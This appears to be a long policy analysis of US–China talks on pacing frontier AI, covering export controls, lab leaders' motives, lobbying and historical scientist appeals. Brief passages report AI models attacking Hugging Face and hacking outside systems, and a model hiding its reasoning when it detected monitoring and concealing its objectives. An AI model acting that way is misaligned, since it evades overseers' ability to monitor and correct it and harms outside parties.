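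Critics of the controls reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China but little of its trust, and that each new restriction reduces that trust. Many people in China saw the September appeals as an attempt to preserve the American lead. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Forlini that Xi was unhappy with recent American moves to contain Chinese AI and would "pursue his own agenda". The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

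The controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could track new AI chips today because a few companies outside mainland China make nearly all the essential parts. Making it harder for China to buy from them gives it more reason to build its own factories, whose records Washington would be less inclined to trust. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, this problem will come later, perhaps after the period that worries Amodei most.

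The record since 2025 does not fully support either side. The controls have not prevented all cooperation, since the two governments agreed to the incident channel while keeping chips out of the talks. But relaxing the controls has not achieved much. Trump approved H200 sales a year ago, and China has not accepted any limit on its AI development since. This is weak evidence, because he was not offering the chips in exchange for one.

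A better test would be to license a fixed number of more advanced chips for Chinese data centers whose operators agreed to inspections, and to stop supplying them if inspectors found cheating. Trump could propose this without waiting for new technology. The offer would give China a reason to accept inspectors, though China would keep the chips it had already received.

### How large is the American lead?

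The United States has a clear advantage in computing power. Brookings says that American export controls and limited capital have left Chinese labs, especially startups, short of it. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, though not all of that is for AI.

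Most estimates put Chinese models months behind American ones. David Sacks put the gap at three to six months in 2025, and earlier this year the Commerce Department judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The article also says industry leaders increasingly describe the two countries' models as neck and neck. In August, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese models took the lead by the end of 2026 or in 2027, though they had not done so by early December.

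These estimates mostly compare publicly available models. The leading American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap may be larger. Chinese labs may be holding models back too. Each government can therefore find an estimate that supports its fears. Washington can believe that it will lose its lead if it pauses for a few months, and Beijing can believe that signing an agreement would mean giving up its chance to catch up.

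Whether these fears are justified depends on the kind of limit. Suppose China is three months behind and both countries agree to develop AI at half their present speed. The gap in capability would stay the same, but Chinese labs would need six months rather than three to reach today's American level. By contrast, under a shared limit on capability, like the one Altman and Brockman proposed, American labs would reach the limit first and wait there for better safeguards, and Chinese labs could catch up three months later.

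So the follower has a reason to refuse a limit on the speed of development, and the leader has a reason to refuse a limit on capability. Altman wants to keep either country from pulling far ahead, which fits a capability limit better. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, which fits a speed limit better.

A lead of a few months may not be worth much to Washington. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If it wouldn't, Washington would lose little by letting China catch up at an agreed limit. But if AI soon becomes able to improve itself quickly, a three-month lead could become decisive. That possibility is Amodei's main reason for slowing down, and it is also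 the best reason for the United States to fear slowing down without China.

Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Beijing might accept a worse deal, or it might try to stop the American program while it still could, so a large lead is less safe for the United States than it looks.

### Copied models and open models

Distillation lets a lab copy another model's abilities without repeating all the research behind them. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy in Washington had called a similar accusation in April "baseless".

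Distillation would weaken an agreement that limited only the computing power used in training. A model trained on another model's outputs can need much less computing power than the original did, so a Chinese lab could stay under the limit and still improve whenever an American lab released a new model. American labs could do the same with Chinese models. The agreement would have to cover access to models as well as chips, and companies would have to identify customers who try to hide their identities.

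But if Chinese labs stay close mainly by distilling American models, it is less dangerous for American labs to slow down first. Chinese labs would then have less to copy, and they could not easily overtake a model by imitating it. Anthropic's claim that copying keeps Chinese labs close is therefore in tension with the fear that China would soon pull ahead. Both could be true if Chinese labs copy where they can but can also do the research themselves. Nobody has publicly shown how much of their progress comes from copying and how much from their own research.

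Open-weight models create a different problem because nobody can recall one after its release. If a lab published a model just below an agreed limit, anyone with enough chips could train it further, including people in countries that hadn't signed the agreement. A pact would need rules about releases, and both governments have reasons to resist them. China is pursuing global adoption of its cheaper open models, and Bessent said in September that the United States needs more open models of its own to compete, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

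The two governments could still agree to hold back only the models that fail tests for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the rest open. China already makes companies get approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, so Xi could order such a rule fairly quickly. Beijing would then lose some goodwill in poorer countries, which it has promised access to AI.

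### Politics in both capitals

Trump believes that the country that leads in AI "wins", and has warned that regulating the technology would help China. This obstacle could disappear fastest, because it depends largely on his opinion. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but shifted a little in June 2026 by setting up a voluntary system for early access to new models. His government also objects to global rules, but that need not block a deal, because two countries can reach one without creating a world authority.

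Congress would be harder to persuade. Morrison Foerster describes predictions that Congress will intensely scrutinize how the administration keeps advanced chips out of China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the November rule could help the department answer its critics. If the administration is tightening controls partly to protect itself from Congress, it will struggle to trade them away a few months later.

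Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, makes any sale of better chips to China look more suspicious. This makes it harder for Washington to offer the concession Beijing most wants. The resignation may also weaken the best-connected opponent of a slowdown.

Xi does not face elections or an independent legislature, so he could impose a slowdown more easily than Trump could. But his government has tied its economic plans to AI. Brookings describes national programs to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and a long effort by the military and security agencies to use it for defense and attack. Chen calls AI "the new internet" for Xi, a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power. Xi would need to present a limit at home as something China had chosen or won, which would be harder with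 a plan that American chief executives announced first.

Talks have some support in Beijing. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing defense conference in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. He was speaking as a former official, and Xi had already accepted dialogue.

### Trade, Taiwan and the Treasury

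Other disputes leave Trump and Xi less time for AI. The truce on tariffs was due to end on 10 November, as was China's suspension of its controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments have extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi will probably have to deal with the truce in Miami in mid-December. They met in Shenzhen for about an hour, and Trump talked about Iran, oil shipments and American farmers in his opening remarks. Chen told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with it could build trust.

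Taiwan is a greater risk to the talks. China suspended climate and military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales there. It could suspend the AI dialogue too. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a limit on chips would depend on factory records from an island that Beijing considers part of China. Negotiators might avoid that problem by getting the records from the companies rather than from Taiwan's government. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of a conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

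The Treasury's role lets Bessent, who leads the talks on AI safety, bargain over AI and trade together. It also gives him more influence over which chips China may buy than his title suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS (2026)).

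Bessent could use that position to bargain, but Beijing could equally conclude that he is mainly interested in containment, despite his talk of shared risks. He gave it grounds for suspicion after Shenzhen, when he said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. He had also voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. The government's main AI testers work in Lutnick's department, so Bessent would need its help to put a promise about testing into practice.

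### What would the agreement be about?

The technology policy analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, told Forlini that the two sides had not even agreed on what role governments should play. China has binding rules on algorithms and training data, and requires companies to label AI-generated content. The United States relies mostly on voluntary promises at the federal level. If Trump agreed to limit the pace of AI development, he would have no clear legal power to make OpenAI or Anthropic comply. Beijing might therefore doubt that Washington can keep its word. A US law would address that doubt, but Congress would have to pass it. Washington also doubts that Beijing would honor an agreement.

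Choosing which models to test is also difficult. As with Musk's plan for companies to test one another's models, Chinese testers would get access to closed American models that they might want to copy. The systems that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased research model, so a plan that tested only released models would miss some of the most important cases.

The term "super intelligence" is confusing because it has two definitions. A treaty that banned "super intelligence" would ban all AI if a court used the White House's definition, and far less if it used the older one. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on Bessent's November speech, spelled the administration's term as one word, "superintelligence", when explaining it. Negotiators could easily prevent this confusion with a paragraph of definitions, but agreeing on a test for whether a system meets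 the definition would take much longer.

### What analysts expect

Before the September summit, Triolo expected any agreement to take a long time because the two sides had not settled these basic questions. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement or consensus "may be near impossible". She thought Trump and Xi could "create political space" without one by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Chen expected them to discuss a promise not to weaponize AI and principles to stop criminals and other groups from using it against banks or critical infrastructure, which neither government wants. None of the three gave a probability.

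The analysts' caution has held up well. The September texts mention the "risks and benefits" of AI, which is about as much acknowledgment as Sacks asked for, and the two governments have not announced a limit on development or published a common test. But these forecasts were for a single summit and are a weaker guide to the next few years. Some of the analysts' reasons are also likely to last longer than others. Officials could need years of technical work to answer Triolo's basic questions, whereas a president who wanted an agreement badly enough could offer chips in exchange for inspections at his next meeting with Xi.

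The Miami meeting seems much more likely to produce an extension of the trade truce or some working details for the incident channel than a deal on the pace of AI development. Officials have already done preparatory work on both, and neither would require Trump to give up the lead he boasts about or Xi to accept being second.

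## Are lab leaders serving their own interests?

Altman and Amodei would probably profit from some of the rules they propose and lose money from others. Mandatory tests could hold back smaller competitors, but a limit on the pace of development would mainly hold back OpenAI and Anthropic, which are ahead. Both companies have accepted some costs for safety, but neither has stopped building more capable models. OpenAI's president was until recently a major donor to a campaign against state AI laws.

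### The case against them

When the labs' employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected, "It is their company. They could just stop," The Next Web reported. Amodei, who signed the statement, is better placed to stop than most chief executives, who can say that their shareholders would replace them. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of stock that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

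A second charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, argues that regulation benefits a company because it "hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

Mandatory testing can hinder smaller competitors because it costs them about as much as it costs a large company. Suppose the tests cost $20 million per model. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so testing one model would cost about 0.1% of that revenue. A startup training a model with 10²⁵ operations would need about 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million, so the tests would more than double the cost of the model. At 10²⁶ operations, training would cost about $140 million and the tests would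 add only 14%. A lower compute threshold for mandatory testing therefore covers more of the dangerous models but also protects incumbents more, unless the law exempts small developers.

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after downloading it, and cheaper tests would not solve that problem for developers. If a law required safeguards that last, an open model with dangerous abilities could not pass, even if a closed model with the same abilities could.

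Other critics point to the timing. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's September essay was "self-serving editorializing" and an attempt to hang on to a "vanishing market lead" over China. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic also struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when its revenue growth slowed to 45% over three months. A company in that position has a reason to want everyone to slow down, although Altman, whose company was doing better, agreed with Amodei the same day.

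Finally, a warning about AI can also advertise it, because a system capable of taking over the world could presumably do an office worker's job. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, makes a general version of this argument, treating predictions of doom as another form of hype. Critics of Anthropic call the practice "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock-market listing, and within days it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown.

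### What the lab leaders can answer

The usual reply to Sinofsky is that labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which stopping alone only helps a rival. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve itself. The dilemma is a good argument against stopping altogether, but a poor one against slowing down a little. Sinofsky was partly right, because Anthropic has since delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

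Most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were employees who had no power to stop their companies, but they could still have a financial stake in the outcome. About half the signatures in an early count came from Anthropic, whose staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Owning shares could bias them in either direction. A slowdown that preserved Anthropic's position might raise the shares' value, while one that hurt the whole industry would lower it.

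The capture argument works better against mandatory testing than against pacing. A capability limit would let both Chinese labs and developers of open models catch up. Someone who only wanted to keep competitors out would ask for expensive tests and no limit on pace. Amodei's June proposal was closer to that than his September one. But Amodei still wants to deny China advanced chips, so this argument doesn't answer Babic. Altman's plan for common rules in both countries is a better answer.

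The marketing theory cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, and it had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models or to help closed labs get strict rules.

A request can also be both self-interested and right. Companies that make fire doors profit from fire codes, but fires are still dangerous. If Amodei's motives were entirely commercial, governments would have good reason to check his evidence and write the rules themselves, but not to assume that AI is safe.

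### What would count as evidence of sincerity?

Calling for a treaty is weak evidence about motives, because a company gives up nothing until China agrees. A lab shows more about its motives when it makes a sacrifice before its competitors do, supports a bill that would restrict its own work, or tells investors the same things it tells presidents. How executives treat warnings from their own staff is especially revealing, because they usually expect nobody outside to find out. A purely strategic company would still pass these tests, but only when it had little to lose by doing so.

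### Lobbying and elections

A company's lobbying spending shows how much it cares about the rules, but not what it wants from them. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, then a company record (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), and $1.2 million in the second. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

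Anthropic's lobbying matches what Amodei says in public. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But export controls also hurt its Chinese competitors, so the lobbying is better evidence that the company is consistent than that it is sacrificing its own interests.

Much more money went into the midterm elections. AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.) Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) describes the two opposing networks that received most of this money.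 Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-authored New York's RAISE Act. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| **Large donors** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, $40 million |
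| **Spending on Bores's primary in June** | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated one supporter of regulation and got another.

These donations are awkward for OpenAI. Brockman, its president, was helping to fund a network that *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. OpenAI says it wants a single set of federal rules, and it can consistently support that while opposing 50 sets of state rules. But Congress had not passed a federal law to replace the state laws, so blocking them would have left less regulation.

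Around the end of September, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely (2026)) attributes this to pressure from staff. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, a criticism of its results rather than its aim.

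The companies' positions on earlier bills fit the same pattern. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down, and asked for federal rules instead. Anthropic sought amendments that softened the bill, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's narrower transparency law, which required little change from the company because it already published much of the required information.

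The Next Web reports that Representative Ted Lieu connected the employees' statement to a proposed AI "kill-switch" bill. If OpenAI or Anthropic campaigned for a version strong enough to stop its own work, that would be better evidence of sincerity than endorsing the statement, which asked only for the tools to slow down later.

### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had sold them for $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's warnings clearly didn't frighten investors away, but the sale doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

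A month earlier, Anthropic had warned those investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the prospectus, the company also admits that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't prove that Anthropic's leaders worry about those risks.

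Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger. It mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, whereas Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This is evidence against the theory that warnings about AI are marketing, because a company that thought such warnings helped sell shares would have emphasized them to investors. But it also means Anthropic was less frank with investors than Amodei is with governments.

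Anthropic's finances give it a strong reason not to slow down for long. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic will have to keep growing quickly to pay for that. It could use the chips to serve customers while it waited to train a new model, so it can afford a short delay, but it might not be able to afford a pause of several years.

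OpenAI put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. While the company stays private, Altman doesn't have to explain a safety delay to public shareholders every quarter, though private investors will also expect a return. Waiting may have been less of a sacrifice than it seems, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

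### Has OpenAI slowed down before?

Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before, and he has said it would do so again without waiting for Congress. The best-known examples are delayed releases. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and it finished training GPT-4 more than six months before releasing it in March 2023. These delays gave testers time, but OpenAI's researchers could keep working on the next model.

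After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI shut down the research model involved. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, mentions a podcast in which Altman said the company had at least partly halted to deal with misalignment. A partial halt is closer to a slowdown in development than shutting down one model is. But OpenAI does not seem to have published which training runs it stopped, or for how long, so outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up.

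OpenAI launched a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, about six weeks after it disclosed the attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) that OpenAI itself had called the model "less monitorable" and reported signs that it hid its reasoning when it detected that it was being monitored. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these problems, and it may also have finished training Astra before the attack. But a slowdown is supposed to give researchers time to fix such problems before release.

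Accounts of what happened inside OpenAI are also damaging. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In April the *New Yorker* used internal documents to argue that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public, according to Tech Brew. Some of those documents were notes by Amodei, who now runs a competitor, so they are not neutral evidence. But at least one broken promise is on the public record. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, then dissolved the team in less than a year.

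Altman's claim is therefore true of some releases and plausible for one research model, but unproven for OpenAI's development as a whole. Outsiders should be able to check the next slowdown. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI limits the scope of their work, can redact confidential information and can ask them to delay publication.

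Anthropic has gone somewhat further by giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the six write. These arrangements are some of the best evidence in the companies' favor, because an executive who planned to ignore safety warnings would not normally invite outsiders to read and report on them.

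### What opponents of pacing stand to gain

Nvidia makes money when AI companies compete to buy its chips, so Huang had an obvious interest in a fast race while he ran the company. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists the reversal of a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China among the rewards large spenders received. Trump had his own reasons to allow the sales, so the lobbying may not have been decisive.

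Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), nearly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in the previous quarter. Zuckerberg told the *New York Times* that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". But Meta was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and strict controls on new models could make that harder.

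In the week before the employees' statement, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta supported an open letter in favor of open-weight models. Such models help researchers and customers who don't want to depend on one supplier. They also benefit Nvidia, which sells chips for running them, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI startups that would have to pay for any new tests. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. Delangue's complaint that closed models refused to help his team during an attack would be just as serious if he had no business to protect.

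The opponents have made fewer visible sacrifices than the labs, but this is weak evidence about their honesty. Huang does not believe AI companies need to slow down, so selling them chips was consistent with his views. Amodei says they do need to slow down, so his conduct deserves closer inspection.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, given Anthropic's $40 million. Even so, the political spending doesn't reflect public opinion, since more than half of Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI development would be good.

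### Should executives help set the agenda?

Governments need lab leaders because nobody else knows as much about unreleased models. No foreign ministry could have discovered on its own what Claude Mythos could do, or warned the US government about weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Executives can also propose ideas that would be risky for a diplomat to raise first, such as a joint speed limit, because neither government loses face if Trump or Xi rejects them.

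The drawback is that unelected lab leaders get to choose which problems presidents hear about. Altman and Amodei talk mostly about loss of control, weapons and the race with China. Voters also worry about jobs, electricity prices and data centers, and sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's money drowns out such concerns. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, adds that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

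In talks between states, Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that a proposal from an American executive serves his company or his government, especially if he also wants to stop China from getting chips. No Chinese lab leader has made a comparable public appeal to Trump. Countries with no frontier lab have even less influence over the proposals, although an AI disaster could harm them too.

Some people inside the labs recognize the problem. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the employees' statement, wrote that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress. He added that this is impossible unless the public and policymakers have enough information, and he wanted the labs to be more open about how they train models and use them internally.

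Governments could use the labs' evidence without following their advice. Executives would report what their models can do and what has gone wrong, and independent testers would check the reports. Officials would then hear from people with no shares in the companies before deciding how much risk to accept. The Security Council did some of this in September by inviting Bengio and Delangue to speak alongside Altman and Amodei. The Trump–Xi talks have no comparable public session, so it is hard to know who is advising the negotiators.

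## Have scientists and companies persuaded heads of state before?

Scientists and companies have persuaded American presidents before, mostly by asking for things that required little of the president. Albert Einstein got Franklin Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium in 1939. The biologist Matthew Meselson helped persuade Richard Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969, and the chemical company DuPont backed the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The request that most resembles Altman's failed. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr asked Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach a rival power about controlling a new technology while they were still ahead.

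### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

Physicists tried something like pacing before Einstein wrote to Roosevelt. In the spring of 1939, a few months after the discovery of nuclear fission, Leo Szilard and other physicists from abroad asked colleagues to stop publishing research on it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot of France refused, apparently because one letter had already gone to an American journal before all the Americans had joined. Publication continued for about another year. A committee of American scientists later kept sensitive papers out of American journals, also voluntarily, but it needed the cooperation of only one country.

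Physicists also asked the US government for help. The Navy met Enrico Fermi in March 1939 and asked only to hear about further progress. Szilard then turned to Einstein. In a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August, Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs (Einstein, 1939, *Einstein-Szilard Letter*). He suggested that Roosevelt choose somebody he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, find a supply of uranium ore and raise money from private donors, but he did not ask for a government program to build a bomb.

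Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and old friend of Roosevelt's, took more than two months to get a meeting about the letter. When they met on 11 October, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funding, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day, according to *Einstein's Letter*, a US Department of Energy history. A week later, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee.

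The committee had little money. The Army and Navy gave it $6,000 in February 1940, and by November 1941 the government had approved uranium projects worth about $300,000. By then, one radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt made much difference to when the United States got the bomb. By early 1941 the American uranium committee thought a bomb was possible but a long way off. British scientists had concluded that it would be much easier to build, and they sent Mark Oliphant to Washington to make sure the Americans understood. Oliphant convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt and had a budget for it, and Bush took the matter to the president. Einstein's letter got Roosevelt's attention, but the British assessment and Bush's support did more to get the bomb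 built.

Einstein also had an easier request to make than the lab leaders do. He was asking Roosevelt to speed up, and Roosevelt had reason to because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Today, fear of a rival makes a president less willing to do what Altman and Amodei want.

### Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the British team working on the bomb, and reached Los Alamos early the next year. He thought the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He expected that keeping it secret from a wartime partner would destroy the Soviets' trust, and with it any chance of agreeing on international control after the war. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his wartime memoranda, in which he accepted that control would mean opening every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to international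 oversight.

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, took Bohr's ideas to him and came away believing the president was impressed. Bohr then went to London to see Churchill. The head of the Royal Society feared, correctly, that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would defeat him. When they met on 16 May 1944, Churchill was busy preparing for D-Day and hardly let Bohr explain himself. Aaserud calls the meeting a disaster in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. Roosevelt was much friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August, and promised to raise the subject with Churchill.

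Less than four weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and rejected the idea. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) states that the suggestion of telling the world about the project, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". It also calls for inquiries into Bohr to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

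Bohr had given them some grounds for suspicion. A Soviet physicist had invited him to Moscow, though he had declined with help from the British secret service. Frankfurter had no clearance to know about the bomb. On 22 September Roosevelt asked Bush how far they could trust Bohr and how Frankfurter had found out.

Bohr's message had also become badly garbled. Bush's notes on that conversation, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), describe Bohr as wanting to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and to leave control of it to the British and Americans after the war. In fact, Bohr wanted an arrangement that excluded no nation. Bush might have been a useful ally, since he privately feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia. But Roosevelt had talked to Churchill without consulting Bush, and Bohr had taken his case to the president through a judge.

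Nobody can know whether openness would have worked. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so Stalin would have learned less from an official announcement than Churchill feared. But he would probably not have let foreigners inspect Soviet industry. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy at the UN in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

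Bohr's experience suggests that people who propose sharing control with a rival risk looking disloyal. Trump made a similar accusation in September 2026, when he said the push to slow AI down might come from China. Amodei's support for chip controls partly protects him from that charge, but it also gave Beijing a reason to attack his plan.

### Meselson, Kissinger and Nixon

In 1963, Meselson toured Fort Detrick, the Army's center for biological weapons, as a government consultant. An officer told him the Army was making anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he thought this was the best reason to stop. Most countries could not afford nuclear weapons but the United States could, so it had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap alternative, whether or not it trusted Moscow.

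Meselson knew Henry Kissinger from Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same building. After Nixon chose Kissinger as national security adviser, they ran into each other at the Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about biological weapons, and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

Others were pushing in the same direction. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected more public criticism of the weapons, and the president's science advisers wanted to abandon them, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons and kept only defensive research. He announced this at Fort Detrick to get more publicity, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have done it.

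Meselson's personal influence is easier to see in Nixon's decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes synthesize. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them as weapons, and Kissinger recommended allowing only synthetic ones. In February 1970 Nixon gave up all of them. Meselson had argued in a paper that keeping toxins would damage the president's credibility, and Kissinger later told him that this was the only point in the paper that had mattered to Nixon. The only source for Kissinger's remark is Meselson's recollection more than fifty years later, but it fits with Nixon's interest in getting credit. The decision was also a small sacrifice, since the chiefs considered only one of the toxins worth developing.

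### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it while beginning a massive expansion of its own program, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The scholar Milton Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 Soviet facilities for research, development and production, according to his testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

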